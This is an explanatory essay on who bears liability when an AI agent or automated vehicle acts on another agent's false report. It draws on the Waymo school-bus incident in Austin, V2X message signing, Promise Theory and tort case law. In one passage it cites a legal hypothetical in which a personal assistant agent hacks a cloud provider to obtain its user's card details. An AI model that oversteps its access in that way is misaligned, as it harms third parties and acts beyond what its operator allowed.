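# Who is responsible when one AI agent relies on another agent's report

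## What it means for one agent to rely on another's report

Machines that act on their own often act on second-hand information. A self-driving car may brake because another car has reported an obstacle ahead. An AI agent, a program that plans and carries out a task over several steps with little human approval, may pay an invoice because another agent has marked the supplier as genuine. In both cases, one agent relies on another's report, which is a statement of fact such as an observation, a result or a claim that a task is done. The reporting side is the agent that makes the report and the people and companies who answer for that agent. The relying side is the agent that acts on the report and the people and companies who answer for it. If the report is false and someone is hurt or loses money, it is often unclear which side should pay.

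### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. An empty Waymo robotaxi, driven by the company's automated system, was coming the other way. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes what happened next in its preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The driving system asked remote assistance, the staff who advise Waymo's cars from a distance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop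 arms still out. The car behind it did the same, but there was no crash.

Shepardson (2026) reported for Reuters, in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, that the assistant was human. Waymo ran both sides of the exchange. It operated the car, and in a letter that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published, it listed Michigan among the places where it operates remote assistance centres. The letter mentions outside vendors only for staff in the Philippines. Any claim would have been against Waymo, whether the fault lay in the answer, in the driving system's acceptance of it or in both, so the question of splitting liability between companies did not arise.

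The NTSB has not said why the assistant answered "No". Its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* still listed the case as ongoing in April 2026. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that the agency has since added another Austin bus incident, from 25 March, to the investigation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman estimated that a final report would likely take 12 to 24 months.

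Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), also opened an inquiry on 9 November 2026, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Waymo had issued a recall in December 2025 because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again before the bus switched off its lights or folded in its stop arm, as it reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Most of the incidents now under review happened after Waymo said the fix was in place. The car's behaviour on 12 January looks much like the old defect, so the wrong answer may be only part of the explanation.

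The "No" could instead have come from another company's AI agent, say one run by a contractor that classifies camera images on request. If the car had then hit a child, the contractor would point out that the car had its own cameras trained on the bus, and Waymo would answer that it had asked a plain question and received a wrong answer. Someone would have to decide which company was responsible, or how much each should pay.

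The same problem comes up in ordinary business software. A buyer uses a purchasing agent and is therefore its operator. Before paying a new supplier, the purchasing agent asks another company's research agent whether the supplier is verified. The research agent says it is, so the purchasing agent pays the invoice. The supplier turns out not to exist, and the buyer loses the money. Here the victim is the operator of the agent that relied on the report, and the loss is purely financial, whereas the child at the bus stop had no dealings with either agent.

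### Who stands behind an agent

Several parties influence what an agent does. A working group from Singapore's legal community listed them in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The model developer trains the language model and builds in its general safeguards. The system builder turns that model into a working agent by choosing its tools, writing its standing instructions and deciding where a human must approve a step. The operator uses the agent for its own purposes, and the user gives it a particular task. Other companies may supply the tools or the platform. One company can fill several of these roles, as Waymo does.

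With two agents the list doubles, though the same party can appear on it twice. The research agent and the purchasing agent might both run on the same developer's model, which would put that developer on both sides of the dispute. Larger systems add an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task among other agents and combines their results. The people who build and operate the orchestrator also join the list.

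The agents themselves cannot be made to pay. IMDA's group took it as settled that AI agents are not legal persons and cannot meaningfully be held accountable. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, took the same position in its July 2026 legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The law firm Freshfields summarises the statement as saying that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be liable, so the law has to allocate responsibility among legal persons, and that existing English law can generally do this without a special regime for AI.

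Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. The section took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It would not ordinarily apply to the Austin collision, which happened in Texas. If the same collision happened in California, the car's operator could not argue that the car acted by itself, but it could still try to show that the contractor's answer caused the collision.

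Contracts settle many of these questions in advance. The buyer and the research company may have agreed who bears the cost of a wrong verification, and the company with more bargaining power usually writes that clause. But a contract usually binds only the parties to it, and the child has no contract with anyone. The law firm Slaughter and May notes in *New statement on liability for AI harms* that the tort of negligence often decides who pays when no contract applies. A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract. Negligence is a failure to take legally required reasonable care that causes harm.

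### Duty, breach, causation and reliance

A claimant must first show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards a given person or class of people. California's general rule is broad. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises it as making everyone responsible for injuries that result from their own lack of ordinary care. Singapore's courts ask whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the claimant and defendant had a close enough relationship, and whether policy counts against a duty. IMDA's group applied this test to a hypothetical case in which a personal assistant agent cannot reach its user's card details and hacks the cloud company that stores them. The lawyers agreed that the harm was foreseeable, but doubted that the assistant's provider was close enough to the cloud company to owe it a duty, since the same reasoning might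 create a duty to the whole world. A research company that answers a particular buyer's question has a much closer relationship with that buyer, but a company whose agent posts its findings where any other agent can read them may not be so close to the people who rely on them.

Breach means the defendant's conduct fell below the standard of reasonable care. A false report does not prove a breach, because careful people and well-tested systems also make mistakes. IMDA's group proposed starting with what each party controlled and then asking what that party could reasonably have done. For the research company, that might mean testing how often its agent calls a fake supplier genuine, and for the buyer, setting a payment limit or requiring a human signature above a certain sum. The group admitted that nobody can yet say with confidence what level of safeguards is reasonable, and it took seriously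 the possibility that harm happens even when every party takes proper care.

Causation links the breach to the loss, and the test usually starts with whether the harm would have happened without the careless act. The answer can be uncertain even when the order of events is clear, as in Austin. Waymo told Senator Markey that its driving system resolves the vast majority of its requests before an assistant has answered. The assistant's "No" may have caused the car to set off if the car was waiting for the answer, but not if it was about to set off anyway. Both sides can also be causes of the same harm. The law then excludes losses that are too remote, but IMDA's group explains that this depends on whether the type of harm was foreseeable, and generally not on how it came about. A buyer that could foresee losing money through its purchasing agent therefore cannot escape liability by saying that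 it never imagined the particular false report.

Reliance is the link peculiar to cases about statements. The relying side must have acted on the report, so a purchasing agent that files verification messages without reading them, and would have paid regardless, has not relied on anything. Where a claim rests on a misleading statement, the law commonly asks for reasonable reliance as well, which means acting on a statement in circumstances where a careful person would have done so. (The child in the altered Austin case believed nothing that anyone said. There the car's reliance is just one step in how the injury came about.)

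When software relies on a report, it is unclear whose reliance counts. IMDA's group thought that courts can often look past an agent to the person who instructed it, though less easily when the agent departs from its instructions. The nearest precedent it discussed is *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 Singapore case about mistake in contract. After a technical glitch, trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and the court had to decide what one side knew. The majority looked at the programmer's state of mind when writing the program. The minority asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades. In the purchasing example, a court following the majority would look at the state of mind of whoever set up the purchasing agent to accept the word "verified", while a court following the minority would ask what a sensible buyer would have made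 of the message at the time. However, the trading programs followed fixed rules, and IMDA's group left open whether either approach suits agents whose behaviour their makers cannot fully predict.

### How a report goes wrong

A report can be false when made. The research agent says that the supplier is on the company register, and it never was.

A report can also be true when made but out of date by the time someone acts on it. For example, a supplier that was on the register in March may have been removed by the time its invoice arrives in June. In the Austin case, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, asked whether a slow connection had left the assistant looking at outdated information. Waymo puts the median one-way delay to its US centres at about 150 milliseconds. But the whole exchange, including the time the assistant takes to look and reply, lasts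 seconds, and a stop arm can swing out in that time.

An ambiguous report leaves the relying agent to pick a meaning. "Verified" might mean that the supplier exists, that the bank account is its own, or that it has delivered goods before. The Austin question was also ambiguous because it asked two things at once. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was a school bus with its signals off. Any misunderstanding this caused would have started with the side that framed the question.

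Finally, a report can change before it reaches the agent that relies on it. Suppose the research agent writes that the company registration checks out but that it could not confirm the bank details. At the handoff, the point where one agent passes instructions or results to another, an orchestrator shortens this to "supplier verified", and the purchasing agent never sees the warning. The research agent's own report was accurate, so whoever runs the orchestrator has to explain why the warning was left out.

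Each kind of fault calls for a different precaution, and the relying agent is better placed to catch some than others. It can catch a stale report by comparing it with what it sees now. Robotaxi companies say that their cars do this. Zoox told Senator Markey that its vehicles would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", even if the human adviser's information was out of date. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) similarly describes remote assistance as advice that the driving system can use or reject. Senator Markey's office reasonably thought that Austin cast doubt on such assurances, because the car had already stopped for the bus and then drove on when a person told it the wrong thing. A purchasing agent with no access to the company register has no comparable way to check a report.

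### Cause, blame and liability

"Responsible" has at least three meanings in these disputes, and people confuse them. Causal responsibility means having helped bring about the outcome, which an AI agent or a faulty cable can do. Moral responsibility means deserving blame. An assistant with a few seconds and a poor picture might deserve little, and a manager who had set an unreasonable pace of work might deserve more, even though the manager never saw the bus. Legal responsibility, or liability, means having to pay or make amends under the law.

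The three do not always occur together. Under strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, a company may have to pay for harm that no one could fairly blame it for. Somebody may well deserve blame for the traffic rule the Waymo broke in Austin, but a negligence claim would fail because the violation caused no injury or loss.

Most of the argument is about legal responsibility, for which there are four proposed answers. The first is that the relying side is responsible for whatever it does based on a report. One form of this view is called the Downstream Principle. The second holds the reporting side liable, as the tort of negligent misrepresentation does when someone loses money by reasonably relying on a careless false statement. Under the third, a court divides the loss between the two sides according to their shares of the blame. The fourth holds the company that chose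 and connected the agents responsible for the result, whichever agent went wrong.

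## The dispute over messages between connected vehicles

In the early 2010s, carmakers and the US government were already arguing over who should pay when a car broadcast a false message to other cars. These short radio messages are part of vehicle-to-everything communication (V2X), which also links vehicles with roadside equipment and other road users. Both sides assumed that a human driver would hear a warning and decide what to do, so their arguments look different when the car acts on the message by itself.

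### What a car broadcasts

A connected car sends out its location, direction and speed up to ten times a second, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. The standard US message, called the basic safety message, also includes whether the car is braking. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017), a proposal to require the radio equipment in all new light vehicles, put the range of these messages at 300 metres or more, nearly double that of some on-board sensors. Radio also reaches around corners and past other vehicles, so a car can receive messages from another car that its own cameras and radar cannot detect.

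The receiving car uses the messages to predict where the sender is going, and warns its driver if a collision looks likely. NHTSA estimated that two such warnings, once every light vehicle had them, could together prevent roughly 425,000 to 595,000 crashes and save 955 to 1,321 lives a year. One warns a driver about to enter a junction as another car approaches from the side, and the other warns a driver about to turn left across oncoming traffic.

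A basic safety message describes only the car that sends it. In cooperative perception, cars also report objects their sensors have detected, such as a pedestrian behind a parked van. These reports are harder to check. A receiving car can often detect the sender and compare its real position with the one in the message, but it cannot detect the pedestrian, which is why the report is useful.

### Certificates, signatures and revocation

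Without some protection, anyone with a suitable radio could broadcast messages that appear to come from a car that does not exist. NHTSA's proposal relied on a Security Credential Management System, an organisation that approves devices and issues them with digital certificates. Each certificate contains a public key, a validity period and the issuing authority's signature. The device keeps a matching private key secret.

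To sign a message, the device computes a hash, which is a short fixed-length code derived from the message and the time. It encodes the hash with its private key, and the result is the signature. The device then broadcasts the message, time, signature and certificate together. The receiving device makes five checks:

1. It computes its own hash of the message and time.
2. It uses the sender's public key to check that the signature matches that hash. If it does, nobody has altered the message since the sender signed it.
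3. It checks that the certificate is still within its period of validity.
4. It traces the signatures on the certificate back to the system's root authority, to confirm that the system issued it.
5. It checks that the certificate is not on the revocation list, the list of certificates that cars should no longer accept.

A car that used one certificate for years would be easy to track, because anyone who recorded its messages could link them. NHTSA therefore proposed giving each car 20 certificates a week and having it switch between them every five minutes. Discarding each certificate after five minutes, as an earlier trial did, would have used about 100,000 a year per car, compared with about 1,050 under the new plan. But this protection also makes it harder for an injured person to find out which car sent a false message. *Towards a Zero Trust Decentralized Identity Management System for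 Secure Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between privacy and accountability, since regulators and crash investigators often need to trace a sender.

An approved device can still break down or be misused, so NHTSA also proposed a way to report misbehaviour. Each car would test incoming messages for plausibility. If a car's reported position jumped 200 metres in a tenth of a second, for example, it would fail the test. Within two seconds, the receiving car would create a report containing the suspect messages, its own messages, the time and place, a list of nearby devices and the test the sender had failed. It would sign and encrypt the report and send it to a central authority, which could revoke the suspect device's certificates. Cars with the updated revocation list would then ignore that device.

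Revocation protects cars from later false messages, but not a car that has already braked in response to the first one. It also depends on how fast the revocation list spreads. *Towards a Zero Trust Decentralized Identity Management System for Secure Autonomous Vehicles* describes these lists' frequent, data-heavy updates as impractical for moving vehicles. NHTSA (2017) recorded a similar objection from Tesla, which had told the agency that the lists would not scale well.

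Tesla also pointed out that cars would need a way to tell whether a misbehaviour report was legitimate. Such a report is one machine's statement about another, and it can be false too. An attacker could get properly working cars blocked by sending false reports about them. NHTSA wanted the authority to weigh reports from several sources before it revoked anything, which would help against a single attacker but less against a group. The agency had not settled any of this. It left a placeholder for the detailed misbehaviour rules and asked for comments on an alternative that required no reporting.

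### A valid signature on a false message

Suppose a car has broken down on the hard shoulder, and a fault in its satellite positioning shifts its reported location by 3.5 metres, about the width of a lane. It now reports that it is standing still in a lane of moving traffic. Its device signs the message correctly, and the message passes all five checks. An approaching car brakes hard for an obstacle that is not there, and a lorry runs into the back of it. Nobody has attacked the system, and the owner of the broken-down car may not know about the fault.

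The signature proves that a device with valid credentials sent the message and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the car was at the position given in the message. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) makes the same point about deliberate attacks, in which a car with valid credentials and tampered sensors can broadcast a false position, speed or hazard and still pass every cryptographic check. Tesla thought that false messages were likely even if the radio system was secure, because the data going into it was not secure.

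NHTSA acknowledged in its 2017 proposal that authentication does not necessarily confirm that a message is accurate, but elsewhere in the proposal it described devices that sign messages properly as "authenticating themselves as accurate sources of information". A carmaker that designed its braking software around the second statement would be trusting signatures too much.

NHTSA warned that a device in a scrapped car could hold up to three years' worth of valid certificates, which a thief could use to send messages that look genuine. It proposed tamper-resistant hardware and discussed devices that erase their keys when someone interferes with them.

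A signature would still be useful in court because it would largely rule out tampering with the report between the two cars, leaving the parties to argue about the sender's data and the receiver's response to it. The sender's owner might also have been warned of the fault. NHTSA proposed that every device alert its user when sensor data fell outside acceptable limits, so an owner who had ignored that alert for months would be in a weaker position than one who never received it.

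*CATS* (2025), a proposed framework for cooperative driving, would add a trust score to the sender's certificate. The score might help a receiving car decide how much weight to give a message, though a car with an excellent record can still develop a new fault.

### Why carmakers feared liability

Concerns about liability predated the proposal. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, listed uncertainty about liability among the main challenges facing the technology in a report written while a road trial was still under way.

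The carmakers argued their case through an industry group, the Vehicle Infrastructure Integration Consortium. A crash might involve two carmakers, the makers of add-on devices, the organisation that issued the certificates and perhaps a hacker. The consortium expected that no contract between these parties would settle who would pay, and that judges would have no earlier court decisions to guide them. Meeting a federal safety standard would not expressly protect a carmaker from being sued. The group wanted Congress to act, and pointed to measures such as immunity from lawsuits, caps on damages and government promises to cover losses. Some companies, but not all, made their support for the technology depend on such protection.

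NHTSA replied in 2014 that these fears were exaggerated. The systems it was considering would warn the driver but not control the car, so the driver would remain responsible for failing to avoid a crash. A driver who sued would also find it hard to prove that a working system would have prevented the crash. The agency thought the warnings were much like the lane-departure and forward-collision warnings already in many cars. Carmakers limited their liability for those by explaining the systems' limits in the owner's manual and making suppliers agree to cover certain losses. They could do the same for the new warnings, and NHTSA saw no need to ask Congress for special protection.

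The comparison with on-board warnings leaves out an important difference in control. A carmaker chooses and tests its own radar and can recall it if it is faulty, but it cannot do this with the radar or positioning equipment in another company's car. A law firm that assessed the risks for the carmakers wrote that the new systems depended to an unusual degree on equipment outside the vehicle. Supplier contracts do not help either, because neither the other car's owner nor its maker is the carmaker's supplier.

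NHTSA's point about proof is also stronger for a missing warning than for a false one. If the system gives no warning and a driver hits another car, nobody can be sure that a warning would have made the driver brake in time. If the system gives a false warning and the driver brakes at once and is hit from behind, the link between the message and the crash is much easier to show. The driver still chose to brake, but the warning was meant to make the driver do so.

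### When the car decides

NHTSA limited its answer to warnings. It said it would revisit liability protection if it ever considered requiring technology that controls the car. Some uses of V2X now involve such control. 5GAA, an industry group of carmakers and telecoms companies, lists emergency braking in response to another vehicle's message among the functions that need safety treatment.

Suppose a driverless taxi is approaching a junction at 50 km/h when it receives a correctly signed message, apparently from a car about to come out from behind a building. The taxi brakes hard, but there is no such car, and a van runs into the back of the taxi, injuring the van's driver. Most of NHTSA's answer no longer helps the carmaker, because the taxi has no driver to hold responsible and the van driver has never read the taxi's manual. The cause of the braking will not be hard to prove if the taxi's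 records show that it braked a fraction of a second after receiving the message and had no other reason to brake.

NHTSA had placed responsibility on the driver because the driver decided what to do. If responsibility still goes with the decision, it now falls on the relying side, the company that built or operates the taxi. That is a reasonable starting point because the company chose how strongly its software would react to messages from unknown senders. However, NHTSA could also expect a driver to look before acting, and the taxi cannot see through a building. If the taxi waits for its cameras to confirm the message, it loses most of the benefit of receiving it early, and at 50 km/h it travels about 14 metres every second it waits.

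So hard braking is not careless merely because the message was false. A sudden stop on an empty road does little harm, while ignoring a true message could kill someone. The choice is harder with a van close behind, and the taxi might do better to slow gently until its sensors have a view into the junction. A court would need to know what the software could detect, what information it had about the sender and whether a milder response was available.

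Removing the driver makes the sending side easier to sue as well. NHTSA expected the driver's decision to weaken most claims against the companies behind the technology. When software turns a message directly into braking, the maker of a faulty transmitter can no longer blame a human for overreacting. (Courts have long dealt with a human version of this problem, in which one driver waves another on into a crash.)

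### What the receiver cannot know

A carmaker normally decides how reliable a part must be before it lets the part control the brakes. The international standard, ISO 26262, uses Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, which run from A to D. The more dangerous a failure would be, the stricter the level and the more rigorous the design and testing. A carmaker can require a supplier to meet a certain level and inspect the evidence, but it cannot do this for a message from a passing car, whose data may come from equipment never intended for emergency braking.

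5GAA's *Safety Treatment in V2X Applications Phase 2* (2025) gives the example of a car that sends another car data from its adaptive cruise control sensor. The sensor works well for detecting objects ahead and measuring their speed along the road. It is less good at measuring sideways movement, and it has blind spots that do not matter for cruise control. Those blind spots may be unacceptable if the receiving car uses the data to stay in its lane, so the receiver needs information about them to determine whether the data is good enough for that purpose.

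The paper therefore asks what else a sender should disclose. Useful disclosures would include the safety level to which the sender's equipment was built, what its sensors can and cannot detect, the conditions in which they are designed to work, and how the sender uses the data. If the sending car relies on the data for its own driving, its maker has probably held the data to a higher standard. The receiver must also be able to tell an empty stretch of road from one that the sender could not see, or it may drive into something that nobody reported.

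Senders have several reasons to withhold this information. It could take up far more radio capacity than the message itself, help someone identify the car, or give away trade secrets. The paper adds that a sender may not want to accept liability for the extra information. If a company tells every nearby car that its data is fit for emergency braking, that statement could later be used against it, so the company may find it safer to leave the information out.

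To get around some of these obstacles, 5GAA suggests that an approval authority could examine the equipment before a model goes on sale and issue a certificate with a trust level, which the car would send along with its data. The car would still have to report changing facts, such as a failing sensor, in its messages. The approach needs agreement between carmakers, regulators and approval bodies, which 5GAA admits would take commercial and political will. It may also clash with the privacy design. 5GAA suggests that receivers could store their assessment of a sender and update it whenever the sender changes its temporary identity, which would be every five minutes under NHTSA's plan.

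5GAA holds that responsibility should stay as close as possible to the side that performs the action. It wants senders to pass on evidence about doubtful data, rather than stay silent, so that the receiver can decide what to do with the data. This is engineering guidance and does not bind a court. It also asks a lot of the receiver, which would be responsible for a decision while the sender could withhold the facts needed to make it well. The position would be much fairer if senders had to disclose at least their safety level and known faults.

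Vehicles in the European Union must carry liability insurance, and an injured person can claim directly against the insurer of the vehicle responsible. The insurer can then try to recover the money from a manufacturer or from whoever is responsible for the car that sent the message. New EU product liability rules, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and make manufacturers strictly liable for defects. When a court decides whether a product was defective, it must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it, so the maker of a car that brakes in response to V2X messages would struggle to argue that a false one was unforeseeable. But the victim must still show a defect, and it is debatable whether acting on a plausible, correctly signed message makes a car defective.

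### Rules and deployment in late 2026

The United States does not require cars to carry this equipment. NHTSA withdrew its 2017 proposal on 20 November 2023. In its Federal Register notice (2023), the agency cited changes in the technology and the available radio frequencies, and did not list liability as a reason. The proposal was built around one radio system, and a rival based on mobile-phone technology, C-V2X, had since emerged. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio use, had also given 45 MHz of the band to unlicensed devices and left 30 MHz for transport.

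American companies and road authorities can still install the equipment voluntarily. The FCC adopted final rules for C-V2X in November 2024. ITS America's *FCC Releases Second 5.9GHZ Report and Order* (2024) welcomed them because users would no longer need temporary waivers. But these rules concern only the use of radio frequencies. In 2026 NHTSA also withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary federal programme for automated vehicles through which it might have examined how driverless cars use outside messages.

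On 3 August 2026, India's transport ministry published a draft rule that would require new vehicles to have vehicle-to-vehicle equipment from October 2028, according to IANS's *Centre proposes smart safety system for vehicles to prevent collisions* (2026). Autocar India's *MoRTH proposes mandatory V2V communication systems from October 2028* (2026) reports that the rule would cover two-wheelers as well as cars and commercial vehicles. IANS describes the alerts as going to "drivers or vehicle systems", so the technology is not limited to warning a human.

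In China, a draft national standard from July 2026 would require C-V2X equipment in new commercial buses, lorries and tractor-trailers, starting 25 months after the standard takes effect. According to an unnamed industry source in *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X* (范, 2026), officials have also begun work on a mandatory standard for installing C-V2X in vehicles more generally. The equipment is still uncommon. Carmakers delivered 344,000 passenger cars with it as standard in the first half of 2026, or 4.03% of the market. In the same article, Li Keqiang, a Tsinghua University professor who works on connected vehicles, expects services that link cars, roads and cloud computers to reach in-car apps and displays in 2026 and to be fully integrated with cars' intelligent driving systems in 2027. If that happens on schedule, Chinese cars could be acting on outside information before India's requirement begins.

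### What a rule for automated receivers would need

NHTSA's 2017 proposal set out in detail what a car must send, but it did not require any particular safety application. Carmakers would have decided how to use the messages. That was easier to defend when a driver decided whether to brake in response to a message.

A rule for automated cars would have to specify what a car may do based on a message alone. It could allow the car to slow gently in response to any correctly signed message, but require stronger evidence before an emergency stop. That evidence might be a radar reading, a certified safety level or a report from a second car with its own sensors. Swerving probably needs a stricter test than braking, because it can put the car in the path of someone who was previously safe.

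The rule would also have to cover senders that disclose nothing about the quality of their data. If receivers must ignore messages from these senders, older cars and cheap add-on devices will contribute little to safety. But companies will have little reason to disclose anything if receivers may treat these messages like any others. A compromise would let such a message trigger a warning or gentle slowing, but never an emergency stop by itself.

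Position reports need a maximum age, because a car at 100 km/h moves almost 14 metres in half a second. The receiver's revocation list needs one too, since a car with an old list may accept messages from a device that other cars already block.

For vehicles that send messages, the rule would need to set a minimum accuracy and specify who must maintain it. The manufacturer is the obvious candidate while the car is new and receives software updates. If the car is fifteen years old and its owner has ignored a fault alert, the owner may deserve more of the blame, although an injured person could usually recover money more easily from an insurer than from the owner.

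Finally, automated cars would have to keep the messages that led them to brake hard or swerve. NHTSA's plan would have stored misbehaviour reports for at least 20 weeks, but a car would create one only if it detected something wrong. The false messages most likely to cause a crash are those that pass every test, and they would not trigger a report.

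## The case for holding the relying side responsible

One view is that the people behind the agent that receives a report should answer for the result, even when the report was false, because that agent pays the invoice or applies the brakes. 5GAA's advice to keep responsibility close to the side that acts is a cautious form of this view.

### Promise Theory and the Downstream Principle

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Mark Burgess, 2026) makes the most sweeping version of this case. It applies Promise Theory, which models any system of people or machines as independent agents that tell each other what they intend to do. In this theory, a "promise" is any signal of what an agent will do. The theory dates from 2004 and was first used to describe CFEngine, a program that manages computers in data centres.

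No agent can promise anything on behalf of another, because an agent controls only its own behaviour. When a research agent tells a purchasing agent that a supplier is verified, it can promise at most that it looked the supplier up and passed on what it found, not that the supplier is honest. If the purchasing agent treats "verified" as a guarantee, it has read more into the message than the research agent could promise.

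Accepting something is a separate promise from offering it, and only the receiver can make that promise. In *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, Burgess (2026) writes the sender's offer as +b<sub>S</sub> and the receiver's acceptance as −b<sub>R</sub>. Only the overlap, b<sub>S</sub> ∩ b<sub>R</sub>, passes between them. If the research agent offers facts about the supplier's registration and bank account, and the purchasing agent accepts only facts about registration, the bank details have no effect. If the purchasing agent accepts nothing, the overlap is empty and the whole report has no effect.

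Under Burgess's Downstream Principle, agents on the receiving end of a promise "have the ultimate power of decision over the outcome". If a provider fails, the receiver "only has its own policy to blame", since it could have found a second provider or planned for the failure. In Burgess's view, blaming a chatbot for a bad answer is no more helpful than blaming a newspaper for bad news.

Burgess then follows responsibility through a typical AI agent, which he treats as a wrapper around a language model that another company provides. Applied to the invoice, the chain runs as follows:

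1. The user asks the purchasing agent to pay the invoice. The agent is responsible for accepting the request.
2. The agent sends the task to the language model, with a list of the tools it can use. The model is responsible for accepting the task and for its reply.
3. The model recommends asking the research agent, which counts as a tool here. However bad the recommendation, the purchasing agent is responsible for following it.
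4. The research agent is responsible for allowing the request. It replies that the supplier is verified.
5. The purchasing agent is responsible for accepting or rejecting that reply. If tools lie about their results, Burgess holds, the agent must reject them.
6. The purchasing agent passes the result back to the model, which recommends payment, and the agent again decides whether to go ahead.

Burgess also expects the agent to protect its user from harm and to resolve any problems involving third parties. The agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for the agent, and the user has final responsibility for using the chain. Since no court can make the agent pay, the owner or the user would have to pay, and Burgess does not explain how to choose between them when they are different people.

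He qualifies the principle. Users normally accept a tool's terms and use it at their own risk, but the provider remains responsible for serious bugs and for failing to make a best effort at what it advertised. Negligent policies for making or accepting the offer can also shift the blame. In complicated cases, he expects a compromise in which several agents share responsibility more often than a single culprit. He also imagines the law treating AI agents first as artefacts, then as minors and only later as responsible individuals.

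These qualifications matter for the invoice. If the research company advertised a register check and its agent never made one, the company broke a promise about its own conduct, and under Burgess's basic rule that promise belongs to the company alone. The principle is most useful for identifying who made the final decision. Burgess separates this causal responsibility from moral responsibility, which he regards as a human judgement that only norms or law can settle. Making the final decision is therefore a reason to look at the relying side first, but the buyer could have made that decision and still have behaved sensibly.

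### Duties that stay with their holder

The law sometimes holds the relying side liable even when it acted sensibly. Normally, someone who hires an independent contractor is not liable for the contractor's carelessness. A non-delegable duty is an exception, because the person who has the duty stays liable even after trusting someone else to carry it out.

In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), Ramona Rath's brakes failed and she hit Kathleen Maloney's stopped car. A garage had overhauled the brakes three months earlier and badly installed a hose, which rubbed against a wheel until it ruptured. The brakes gave no warning, and only a mechanic would have noticed the fault. The California Supreme Court accepted that Rath had not been careless but still held her liable. Chief Justice Traynor reasoned that the owner benefits from the car, chooses the garage, and can insist on one that is able and willing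 to reimburse her if its work causes an accident.

Traynor refused to make drivers strictly liable for brake failures, so the rule applies only if somebody was careless. In *Maloney v. Rath*, the garage was careless. Suppose a court extended the rule to the altered Austin case, in which a contractor's AI agent gave the wrong answer. If the contractor had tested its agent badly, the robotaxi company would have to compensate the injured child, however carefully it had picked the contractor, and could then try to recover the money from the contractor. If everyone had taken proper care, the child would get no compensation under the rule.

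It is far from certain that a court would go that far. The UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013) concerned a ten-year-old who suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson. The teacher and lifeguard worked for a contractor. The court held that the education authority had a duty to ensure that whoever gave the lesson took reasonable care. But Lord Sumption called such duties exceptional, and wanted to "prevent the exception from eating up the rule". Leaving aside older cases about dangerous work and hazards on the highway, he found five features in the cases that impose them:

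- The claimant is especially vulnerable or dependent, as a patient or a child is.
- The claimant was already in the defendant's care, and the defendant had taken on a positive duty to protect them.
- The claimant has no control over how the defendant performs that duty.
- The defendant has handed part of the duty, and the control over the claimant that goes with it, to someone else.
- That person was careless in doing the very thing the defendant had taken on.

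A child at a bus stop is vulnerable but is not in the care of a company whose car is passing. Traynor's reasoning fits better because it concerns dangerous machines on public roads, though courts would have to extend it from a purchased brake repair to a purchased answer. The reasoning fits a message from a passing car much less well, because the receiving company neither chose the sender nor has a contract with it.

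The invoice case needs no such doctrine because the buyer has lost its own money. Holding the relying side responsible just means that nobody compensates the buyer.

### The driver who waves another on

Courts have dealt for decades with a simple kind of report, one driver waving another through. In the Ohio Supreme Court's *Jura v. Row* (1963), often cited as *Van Jura v. Row*, Row was waiting to turn left across three oncoming lanes when a lorry driver stopped and waved him through. The lorry hid the kerb lane, and Row turned into the path of another car. He said he had relied entirely on the wave. A passenger in the other car sued Row and that car's driver. The trial judge told the jury to find for both defendants if the lorry driver's wave had caused the crash, and the jury did so.

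The Ohio Supreme Court held that this instruction was wrong. State law required Row to make sure that the turn was reasonably safe, and he could not hand that task to a stranger. The wave was an act "of courtesy, not obligation". The Ohio Court of Appeals later quoted the official summary of the ruling in *Duval v. Mears* (1991). Under that summary, a driver who turns blind on a signal and without due care is negligent as a matter of law, which means the question does not go to a jury.

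The courts in *Jura v. Row* and *Maloney v. Rath* both referred to duties that cannot be delegated, but Row's position was much weaker than Rath's. Rath had done what a careful owner would do, while Row had not looked, and the court refused to count the lorry driver's looking as Row's.

Other courts have ruled directly that the driver who waves owes no duty to the person hurt. In the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Peka v. Boose* (1988), the judges held that a wave was "nothing more than permission to cross in front of her car" and no assurance about other lanes. In *Gilmer v. Ellington* (2008), the California Court of Appeal considered a driver who was talking on a mobile phone when another motorist, Kyseme Ellington, waved her into a left turn. She hit a motorcyclist, Daniel Gilmer, who sued them both. The court threw out the claim against Ellington, and gave three main reasons:

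- The law puts the duty to look on the driver who turns, so a polite driver who gives way deserves no moral blame.
- A driver who gives way can judge the traffic behind only through mirrors, which distort distance, and cannot know how fast the other driver will turn.
- If the driver who waves could be liable, turning drivers might take less care and rely unthinkingly on ambiguous signals, or claim that they had.

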